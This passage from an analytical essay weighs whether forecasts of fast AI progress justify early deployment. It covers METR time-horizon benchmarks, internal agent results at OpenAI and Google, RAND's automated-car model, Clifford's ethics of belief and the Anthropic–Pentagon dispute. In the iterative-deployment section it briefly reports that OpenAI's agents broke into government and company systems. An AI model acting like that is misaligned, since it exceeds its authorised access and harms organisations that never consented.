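METR gives AI models self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and a program scores the results. Lee contrasts this with real workplaces, where tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR scored their work holistically instead of by algorithm.

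Developers can also train their models for a known test. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) notes that only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, covered tasks of two to four hours for one Claude model. METR's main task collection came with a published description of every task, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could train its model on similar ones. This doesn't show that any company did so. A commenter defends the trend, arguing that many other curves fitted to the same data also show exponential growth. That answers a statistical objection, but it doesn't help if training has made the tasks unrepresentative.

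Extrapolators point to similar growth on other benchmarks, but a critic of METR, commenting at Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues that those benchmarks share METR's faults. The critic says that annotators guessed many of the task times, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that the leading companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. If so, the benchmarks' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be. The pretraining loss figures in the previous section are harder to dismiss this way, because they involve no task times and OpenAI kept the code sample out of training.

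A deeper reason to expect uneven progress is that reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding success, so it needs a way to recognise success. A computer can check a program or a proof, but it can't easily judge the choice of a research direction, which may take years to show results. If recent gains come mainly from this kind of training, AI could surpass the best programmers and then stall at work that nobody can evaluate quickly. This objection is about whether AI will surpass people at such work, as well as when.

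#### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, METR published results on tasks chosen to test judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance.

On the first task, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. METR itself describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements can both be true if "the bar" means something less than usefulness, such as a design worth discussing.

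The finding that none was useful matters most to someone who wants an AI to design evaluations this month, but the change over the year matters more for forecasting. That change is evidence against the idea that models cannot improve at work that is not marked automatically. The evidence is weak, though, because two points on a verbal scale do not show how fast the next step will come. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

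### Real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can now compare benchmark results with how AI performs on work their own employees give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents' performance varies widely around the average, depending on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

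The sample also changes over time because employees decide what to delegate. OpenAI noted in an earlier post, from September, that employees were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% would understate how much the agents improved. But employees may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would have the opposite effect.

In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, its agents were still failing more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Both claims can be true, because an agent can be capable of long tasks without completing them reliably.

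#### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these discredit the popular forecasts. Naam compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found in internal use with two kinds of benchmark-based estimate. One converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the horizon METR would be expected to find. The other comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI soon becomes superhuman at AI research.

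| Benchmark-based estimate, at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the company's own model, from its ECI score | 33 | 41 |
| Leading models on 1 September 2026, from ECI scores | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Extrapolating the benchmark gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models, more than half a working week. Dividing that by Naam's ratios gives internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so an employee who wants an 80% chance of success can delegate a job of about ten minutes.

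The benchmark side of this comparison is weak. In METR's formula with b = 1, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 107 hours, more than three times the longest task in the collection METR used until November. The 80% figure also comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure. METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two parameters, so getting better at very hard tasks can flatten it and shorten a model's 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. An error of that size could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold or widen it to 330-fold.

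Naam records three replies from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This is fair, but it does not support the forecasts that use the ECI to extend METR's chart. It suggests that the conversion is flawed, and that METR's own measurements may be more accurate than Naam's title implies.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be so far ahead of its rivals that data from OpenAI and Google are a poor guide to the best models. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, but it can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because Naam gets those by comparing each company's internal results with an estimate for that company's own model. He complains, reasonably, that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

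The last reply, that some real tasks are impossible, is stronger than it may sound. Employees ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another company's software. If a fifth of delegated tasks are like this, even a perfect system can succeed at no more than 80% of them all, and any imperfect system has an 80% horizon of zero.

A smaller share still has a large effect. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible and that on the rest the model follows METR's curve, with b = 1 and a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours:

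> chance of success = 0.85 / (1 + t/3.2)

This gives success rates of 80% at 12 minutes and about 45% at 2.8 hours, very close to both of OpenAI's results. On the possible tasks alone, the same model has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a factor of four, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about eightfold. But the 15% share of impossible tasks is invented, and a model that fails unpredictably at easy tasks would produce the same flat curve. Finding out which explanation is right would require examining the failed tasks.

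#### A constant gap or a growing one

If the 33-fold gap is entirely real and stays the same size, it amounts to about five doublings, so AI would reach any given level in real work between a year and a half and three years after reaching it on benchmarks. That delay would matter a great deal for plans about 2028, but it would give little reason to think AI will never reach that level.

Naam says, however, that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than the extrapolations assume, and the crossing could come many years later. This is the most serious challenge to the extrapolators so far, because it concerns the doubling time.

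But the 50% figures are in line with METR's estimates. A rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means the odds of success nearly tripled. With b = 1, the horizon nearly tripled too, which gives a doubling time of about five months, between METR's estimates of 3.6 and seven months. Four months of data on 80% horizons, which a few impossible tasks can distort, are too little to outweigh this. Performance on real work probably lags well behind performance on benchmarks, but there is not yet good evidence that it is improving much more slowly.

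A METR experiment also suggests that newer models help with real research, though less than the benchmark curves might imply. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result, too, could be measured with a clock, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgment.

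### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

The time horizon may also be on the early part of an S-curve, like the number of bacteria in a dish, which doubles at a steady rate until food runs short and then levels off. The usual formula for such a curve is:

> h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here h is the horizon at date t, L is the ceiling, r sets the rate of growth and m is the date at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to:

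> h(t) ≈ L × e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

This is exponential growth, and the ceiling L and the midpoint date m appear only in the product L × e^(−rm). If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the product and the early curve stay the same. We can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but not the ceiling.

The table shows how little difference a ceiling makes at first, assuming a horizon of 40 hours today and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months.

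| Ceiling | Growth rate today, compared with no ceiling | Time until a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 96% | never |
| 4,000 hours | 99% | 24 months |
| 1,000,000 hours | over 99.9% | 20 months |
| None | 100% | 20 months |

If AI's time horizon had a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it would never reach a working year, yet today its doubling time would be only about 4% longer than with no ceiling. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis estimates the doubling time only to within 10%, so it could not detect such a difference. Moss found the same problem in METR's actual data. Four reasonable models fitted the data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

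METR's reply that growth has not slowed is good evidence against the claim that growth is already ending, but weak evidence against the claim that it may end in a year, because the curves would look the same today whether or not it did. Critics can't infer a limit from the chart either. To argue that a limit is near, they need other evidence, such as an input that is about to run short.

#### Which inputs could run short

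Limited computing power is the best-documented reason these trends might slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the slowdown to reinforcement learning. When this training takes 1% of a company's computing budget, the company can increase it tenfold without buying much more computing power. Once the training takes half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

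The argument is sensible, but the slowdown had not appeared by November. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The forecast has another year to come true. Even if it does, growth would return to the older pace, which would delay the crossing but not prevent it.

Data could also run short. People have written only so much text, and models have already trained on a large part of it. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because a model can produce its own attempts, but it needs good tasks that can be marked reliably. Such tasks are plentiful in programming and mathematics and much scarcer in, say, diplomacy. A data shortage would therefore probably limit progress at a different level in each field.

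Money limits all the others. If a company has to triple its spending every year to stay on the trend, a $10 billion programme would cost $810 billion four years later. At some point investors will want revenue that justifies the next increase. More efficient methods can lower the cost, so this dispute depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own research.

The evidence on that point is mixed. OpenAI's September post says that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments. Mowshowitz, by contrast, reports an absence of bottlenecks at Anthropic. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about it.

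Any of these shortages could delay the point at which AI surpasses human performance. It is probably too late for them to keep AI below human level on well-specified software tasks that take a few hours, but a lasting shortage could still do so on year-long projects and on work that depends on judgment.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new methods, useful products and widespread adoption arrive on different timescales, and that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. They compare AI to electric power, which factories took decades to benefit from because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked in them. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

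This argument counts against a common inference from the trend, that society will change as quickly as benchmark scores do. A model could outperform every radiologist on a test while hospitals take another ten years to change how they work. The argument leaves open whether and when AI capability will pass human performance.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in some tasks, such as forecasting political events, no amount of progress would let AI beat trained people by as wide a margin as it does in chess. Much of the outcome in these tasks depends on chance, and they think trained people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. This is plausible for some tasks, but AI could still be slightly better than the best forecasters and answer thousands of questions in the time they need for one.

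In November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations. He said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and added that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

The argument about adoption is weakest inside AI companies. They don't have to wait for a regulator or retrain a reluctant workforce before they use a new model in their own research. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing power for their coding agents. If AI does accelerate its own development, it will do so in the industry where the adoption lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is likely to be shortest.

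## The case for deploying now because systems are improving

Even if the forecast is right and AI will outperform people at some job within a year or two, an organisation still has to decide when to start using it. People who favour early deployment point out that waiting for proof has drawbacks too, and that cautious organisations tend to overlook them.

### What waiting costs

Delaying deployment can harm the people who would have benefited. An article in Communications of the ACM compares this to drug approval. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a dangerous drug, everyone can see the victims, but if it holds back a good one, patients may suffer or die without anyone connecting this to the delay. The article's example of a good drug held back is misoprostol, an ulcer drug, in the early 1980s. A regulator who hears about only the first kind of mistake will probably be too slow.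 The example relies on hindsight, though, because a regulator has to decide before anyone knows which drugs will turn out like misoprostol.

Real use also exposes faults that tests miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool from the health records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly "predicting" what a doctor had already noticed, and it failed in hospitals, where it did not have that information in advance. This is a good argument for trying systems in real conditions but a weaker one for trusting them, because a hospital could probably have found the fault by running the tool silently alongside its doctors for a few months.

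Institutions also adapt slowly, as factories did with electric power. A public office may need years to change its forms, contracts and training, so if it waits for proof before starting, the public may not benefit until years after the proof is available.

### RAND's model of automated cars

The most careful calculation of the harm from waiting concerns cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, compared two policies: allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

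Their model estimates road deaths in each future year, with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to supply:

- how much people will drive, and whether automated cars will make them drive more
- how quickly ordinary cars will become safer
- when automated cars will go on sale and how fast they will spread
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements

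Leaving out changes in how much people drive, the core of the calculation is:

> lives saved in a year = deaths expected without automated cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. If automated cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save 185 lives a year. If they drove half the miles and were 90% safer, they would save 16,650. Almost all the benefit therefore comes later, when the cars are both common and much safer. The case for early release is that it makes this happen sooner.

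Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 different futures. Early release saved more lives in most of them in the near term and in all of them in the long term. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths. At worst, it cost more than half a million extra lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of scenarios in detail:

| | Early release | Waiting |
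|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn from the miles they drive, so a large fleet improves faster than a few test vehicles. Waiting would match early release only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves consider implausible. In these two scenarios, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, but it gives them a 20-year head start in replacing ordinary cars. Much of the gain probably comes from that head start. This matters for other kinds of AI because a company can update a chatbot for every customer overnight, whereas people keep their cars for years. The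 closest equivalent to slow car replacement is how slowly institutions reorganise.

Kalra herself did not recommend release at the first sign of an advantage. She said that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, which might cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report.

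#### The 10% is an assumption

The model takes the car's safety on the day of release as an input. Under the early policy the cars are 10% safer by definition, so none of the 500 futures includes a regulator who wrongly believes this. If the cars in the first calculation were really 10% more dangerous, they would cause 185 extra deaths a year instead of preventing 185.

RAND acknowledges that nobody had an accepted method for telling whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, explain how easily a comparison can go wrong. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fleet that stays on good roads in fair weather could look far better than the average driver without driving any better. New cars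 also have safety equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, that many older cars lack. A new car could therefore beat the national average even if its computer driver made it less safe than the same car with a person at the wheel. A 10% advantage is small compared with errors like these, and confirming it from deaths alone takes far more driving than a new fleet has done.

Kalra and Groves therefore make a strong case for releasing a car shown to be modestly safer than human drivers, without waiting for perfection. Their case barely depends on a forecast. A car that really is 10% safer saves lives even if it never improves, unless it leads people to drive much more. The forecast matters because, if cars will keep improving, waiting loses more lives.

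Koopman and Widen distinguish this from a more radical argument, that a higher death rate now could be worth accepting because it brings much safer cars sooner. They think the industry relies on this argument without quite making it. The argument depends entirely on the forecast, and RAND's results do not support it, since the early policy RAND tested never allows cars that drive worse than humans.

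### Iterative deployment

OpenAI defends early release mainly as a way to learn. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a series of gradually stronger systems, watch what happens and use the lessons to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest defence of this policy.

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers can learn little about AGI from today's systems, so they should treat these systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially held back for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a continuous series of systems. If so, developers can use each system to prepare for the next, society has time to adjust, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

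This argument depends on AI improving smoothly and on lessons from one model carrying over to the next. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might limit these to trusted users or release only tools those models have developed.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the post's burden of proof subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious problem for a policy that gathers much of its evidence after release, because the evidence for holding a model back may not exist yet.

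OpenAI has been more cautious in 2026 than the slogan suggests. In June it gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several weeks of test attacks on the company's safeguards before that release. The company still said it believed in broad access, and Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes it as saying that such a government process should not become "the long-term default". In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed calls to pace AI development and accepted that doing so would have downsides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

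Altman defended iterative deployment again in November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into government systems and those of several companies. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a New York Times report, says that he called the incidents learning experiences and described contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe. He is probably right that laboratory tests can't find everything. But the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in this learning. There are also steps between laboratory testing and full release, and OpenAI uses some of them, including limited previews and outside evaluators.

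### Building for the model six months from now

Developers often give a more modest version of the advice to start early. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny, who created the programming agent at Anthropic, tells founders that the company builds "for the model six months from now." The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* reports Altman's similar view, from an earlier interview, that 95% of startups should assume models will keep improving rapidly.

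The argument is that companies waste effort when they build scaffolding, the instructions and software that compensate for a model's weaknesses. In Versolexis' transcript of the Y Combinator interview, Cherny estimates that scaffolding improves performance by perhaps 10% to 20%, and that the next model then makes that gain disappear. His own team's experience provides some evidence. Willison, a programmer who published an edited transcript of a July 2026 conversation with the team, notes that they had recently cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80% because newer models no longer needed so many.

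A team can build for a future model without trusting the current one. Cherny says that when Claude Code came out in February 2025, it wrote about 10% of his code and he wrote most of the rest by hand. Its first uses at Anthropic included routine commands and unit tests (small checks on a program), where a mistake does less damage. By July 2026 an AI agent was submitting 65% of the team's changes to the product, but people still reviewed the critical ones, according to Willison.

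Rahul Sengottuvelu of Ramp comes closest to deploying based on a forecast. If an agent does not work yet, he says in Anthropic's *Office Hours*, you have to trust that it will, and "With that belief alone, just ship it and wait." Yet he and his colleague Austin Ray also describe giving agents read-only access to data, strict limits on what they can reach, and several layers of safeguards. Ramp can deploy an agent early and wait for a better model because these measures limit the damage the current one can do.

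These are also the people whose bet succeeded. Cherny admits it "wasn't obvious" the models would become good at programming, and founders whose bets failed are interviewed less often. As an Anthropic engineer, Cherny can also try new models before customers do, so he has to guess less about what models will be able to do in six months than a benefits office would.

### What early deployment costs the benefits office

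Take the invented benefits office again, where staff get 4% of 100,000 claims a year wrong, but with a slightly worse system. This one gets 6% wrong, and its error rate halves every year. After t years, it makes errors at a yearly rate of:

> 6,000 × 2^(−t)

This falls to the staff's 4,000 when 2^t = 1.5, which is after 0.585 years, or about seven months. If the office deploys at once, the extra errors up to that point are the area between the two curves:

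> (6,000 / ln 2) × (1 − 2/3) − 4,000 × 0.585 ≈ 550

Once the system makes fewer errors than the staff, it begins to offset the extra errors it made earlier, slowly at first because the two error rates are still close. Offsetting them all takes about eight months. Whether early deployment reduces total errors therefore depends on how long after that point a more cautious office would have started.

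| A cautious office would start | Effect of deploying now instead |
|---|---|
| At the crossing | 550 more errors |
| 8 months after it | About even |
| 12 months after it | 570 fewer errors |
| 24 months after it | 3,100 fewer errors |
| Never, because improvement stops today | 2,000 more errors a year |

The argument about slow institutions has force here, because public offices can easily take more than eight months to buy a system, retrain staff and rewrite forms. But most of that work can go on while caseworkers still make the decisions. If it takes a year, an office that starts preparing today will be ready five months after the crossing and will make about 330 fewer errors than one that hands over the decisions today. This slowness is a good reason to start preparing early, but it is a reason to hand over decisions early only if the office can't prepare without doing so.

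The calculation also assumes that the system improves at the same rate whether or not this office uses it. If the office's own use made the error rate halve every six months, deploying at once would cause only about 65 extra errors by the seventh month, and the rate would by then be 2.7% instead of 4%. RAND similarly assumes that cars improve through use, which is reasonable for a national fleet, but a single office contributes much less. Most of its system's improvement probably comes from new general models, which will arrive anyway, so the office can wait while others deploy, though if every office waited, none would produce the experience they all need.

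The largest risk is that improvement stops. Suppose a cautious office would deploy 19 months from now, 12 months after the crossing. Deploying today instead prevents 570 errors if the trend holds, but adds about 3,170 over those 19 months if improvement stops at once. Early deployment is then worse on average if the chance of a stall is above about 15%. If the office notices the stall and returns the work to its staff after three months, it adds only 500 errors, and early deployment is better on average if the chance of a stall is below about 53%. To do this, the office has to keep checking a sample of decisions and retain enough caseworkers to take the work back.

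### Who pays, and what cannot be undone

Counting errors or deaths treats everyone's losses as interchangeable. The roughly 550 extra wrong decisions affect people who claim in the first seven months, while the later reduction in errors benefits people who claim after that. A lower error rate next year doesn't help a family that can't pay its rent this spring. Koopman and Widen describe the same transfer of risk between present and future road users, and call it ethically controversial. They add that future benefits should be discounted, partly because they may never arrive.

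Defenders of early deployment can reply that waiting also harms people today. This is a good reply when the system is already better than people. If a car is 10% safer, today's road users as a group gain from its release. The reply fails for the 6% system, because today's claimants would do better with the caseworkers.

Even a system that is better overall can be worse for some people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) considers the argument that delaying automated cars harms those who die in the meantime, and answers that society might not accept fewer deaths overall if more cyclists died. Similarly, a system that makes fewer errors on benefit claims overall could make more for some groups of claimants, and the office can find out only by recording who the errors affect.

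Some deployments are also hard to reverse. An office that uses AI to draft letters can stop the next day, but one that has replaced its caseworkers with AI has to hire and train new ones first. Even software that a company can withdraw quickly may do harm before then. Koopman and Widen point out that every car in an automated fleet has the same computer driver, so one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company rolls it back. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone needs to run a copy) can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

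## The case for withholding trust until the system itself has been tested

People who want to withhold trust think an AI system should be allowed to act unchecked only on the basis of evidence about how that system performs on the task it will do, in the conditions where it will work. They can accept the whole forecast, and that waiting also harms people, and still hold this view, because the forecast describes a later system. If next year's model will make half as many errors on benefit claims, that is a reason to test it when it arrives.

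This position restricts uses that depend on trusting the system and allows most others. The benefits office could buy the 6% system now and have it draft every decision, as long as caseworkers check each draft before signing it. But the office could not let the system refuse claims by itself until results on the kind of claims the office handles showed that the system was good enough.

### Clifford's shipowner

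The best-known argument for this principle is a story in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford. A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old vessel that was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, and so acquires "a sincere and comfortable conviction" that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

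Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. His sincerity is no defence, because his evidence did not entitle him to believe the ship was safe. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and finds the owner just as guilty, because his evidence was no better. The same reasoning applies to a company that deploys an untested system, even if no harm results.

The shipowner had better evidence than the forecast argument offers, because at least his own ship had made the earlier voyages. The forecast argument is more like the reasoning of an owner who sees shipyards launch a stronger ship every year and sends out his old one because next year's will be excellent.

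Clifford's rule is that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. That is too strict, since plenty of poorly supported beliefs harm nobody. The case for testing AI requires only a much weaker rule, for situations like the shipowner's, where an inspection is possible and other people bear the risk. Clifford also warned that a credulous society will "lose the habit of testing things", a phrase quoted in a hostile notice in The Spectator in January 1877. An office that skips a test once without consequences will find it easier to skip the next one.

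The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which the forecast argument conflates. "Trustworthiness is more important than trust," she says in the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*. "Trust is the response." A persuasive forecast can make people trust a system more without making it more trustworthy. In *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill (2013) rejects the common aim of having more trust and argues that sensible people place trust where it is deserved and mistrust where it is not. Whether trust is deserved depends on the task. In her example, you might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

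### When the evidence comes only after acting

William James answered Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*. He argued that some facts depend partly on our believing in them first: "faith in a fact can help create the fact". A person who refuses to be friendly until he has proof that you like him will probably never get the proof. James allowed believing before the proof only when evidence can't settle the choice and the choice is forced, meaning that declining to choose amounts to choosing.

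Faith in an AI system does not lower its error rate. It may help indirectly, because staff who expect a system to work will put more effort into learning its quirks and reporting its faults. But an office rarely has to choose between trusting a system and refusing it. It can run the system alongside its caseworkers without using the output, or let it act under supervision. Clifford thought it could be a duty to act on mere probabilities, because acting and watching the results produces evidence that may justify belief later. So both men could approve a trial, and neither gives the office a reason to stop checking during one.

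James's reply is stronger when supervision prevents the office from learning what it needs to know. For example, claimants might appeal more or less often once no caseworker has looked at their case, and a supervised trial can't show which. The office could find out by letting the system decide a few hundred low-value claims that staff can reopen later. The reply also applies in emergencies. If an outbreak has overwhelmed every doctor in a district, an untested diagnostic system may be the only alternative to no diagnosis, and waiting for evidence is a decision to go without one.

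### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of Claude. It kept two contractual prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objects to mass surveillance mainly because it is incompatible with democratic values, an objection that no test result would change. He defends the prohibition on fully autonomous weapons by saying that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough".

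Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable but that the Pentagon had not accepted. This is almost a pure case of withholding trust until the system itself has been tested. Amodei's company expects rapid progress, and he thinks a later model may well perform this task, but he declines to let the present one act alone on it.

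The statement contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how far below the necessary standard Claude is. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei told the Pentagon by email that he based this judgment on Claude's training and testing. A supplier's warning against a lucrative use of its own product deserves some weight, though this supplier had a public reputation for caution to protect. Either way, under the principle at issue, whoever wants to remove the human has to supply the evidence.

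The Pentagon's answer was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In a meeting on 24 February, according to an undisputed account in the court's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said other suppliers had never raised them. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In none of these statements did either man claim that Claude can reliably choose targets.

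Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better argument for the Pentagon: a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of mission-critical software creates operational uncertainty. A commander does need to know that the software will be available tomorrow. But this concerns the supplier's reliability, and a cooperative supplier could still sell a model that fires on the wrong people.

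#### Where the litigation stands

After the refusal, Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two laws, and got opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
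| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Central reason | The government retaliated against protected speech, and Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk | The law's broader definition covers a supplier that restricts its product, whatever its motives |
| Status | In effect when the appeals court ruled | Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October |

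In the second case, the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

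The two courts disagreed about what testing can settle, though neither decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets. Anthropic said it could not alter a model once the Pentagon had it. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training, and could not use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The California court had noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before operational use, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden problem. Both courts implicitly assumed that results for one version don't automatically carry over to the next.

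The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, rests on the same assumption. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the version in force in March 2026 required systems to be robust enough to limit failures and their consequences, and required retesting if a system's operation changed, for instance through machine learning. DefenseScoop (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. Nobody can know whether a test is an unnecessary barrier until someone has run it.

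### Testing duties in civilian law

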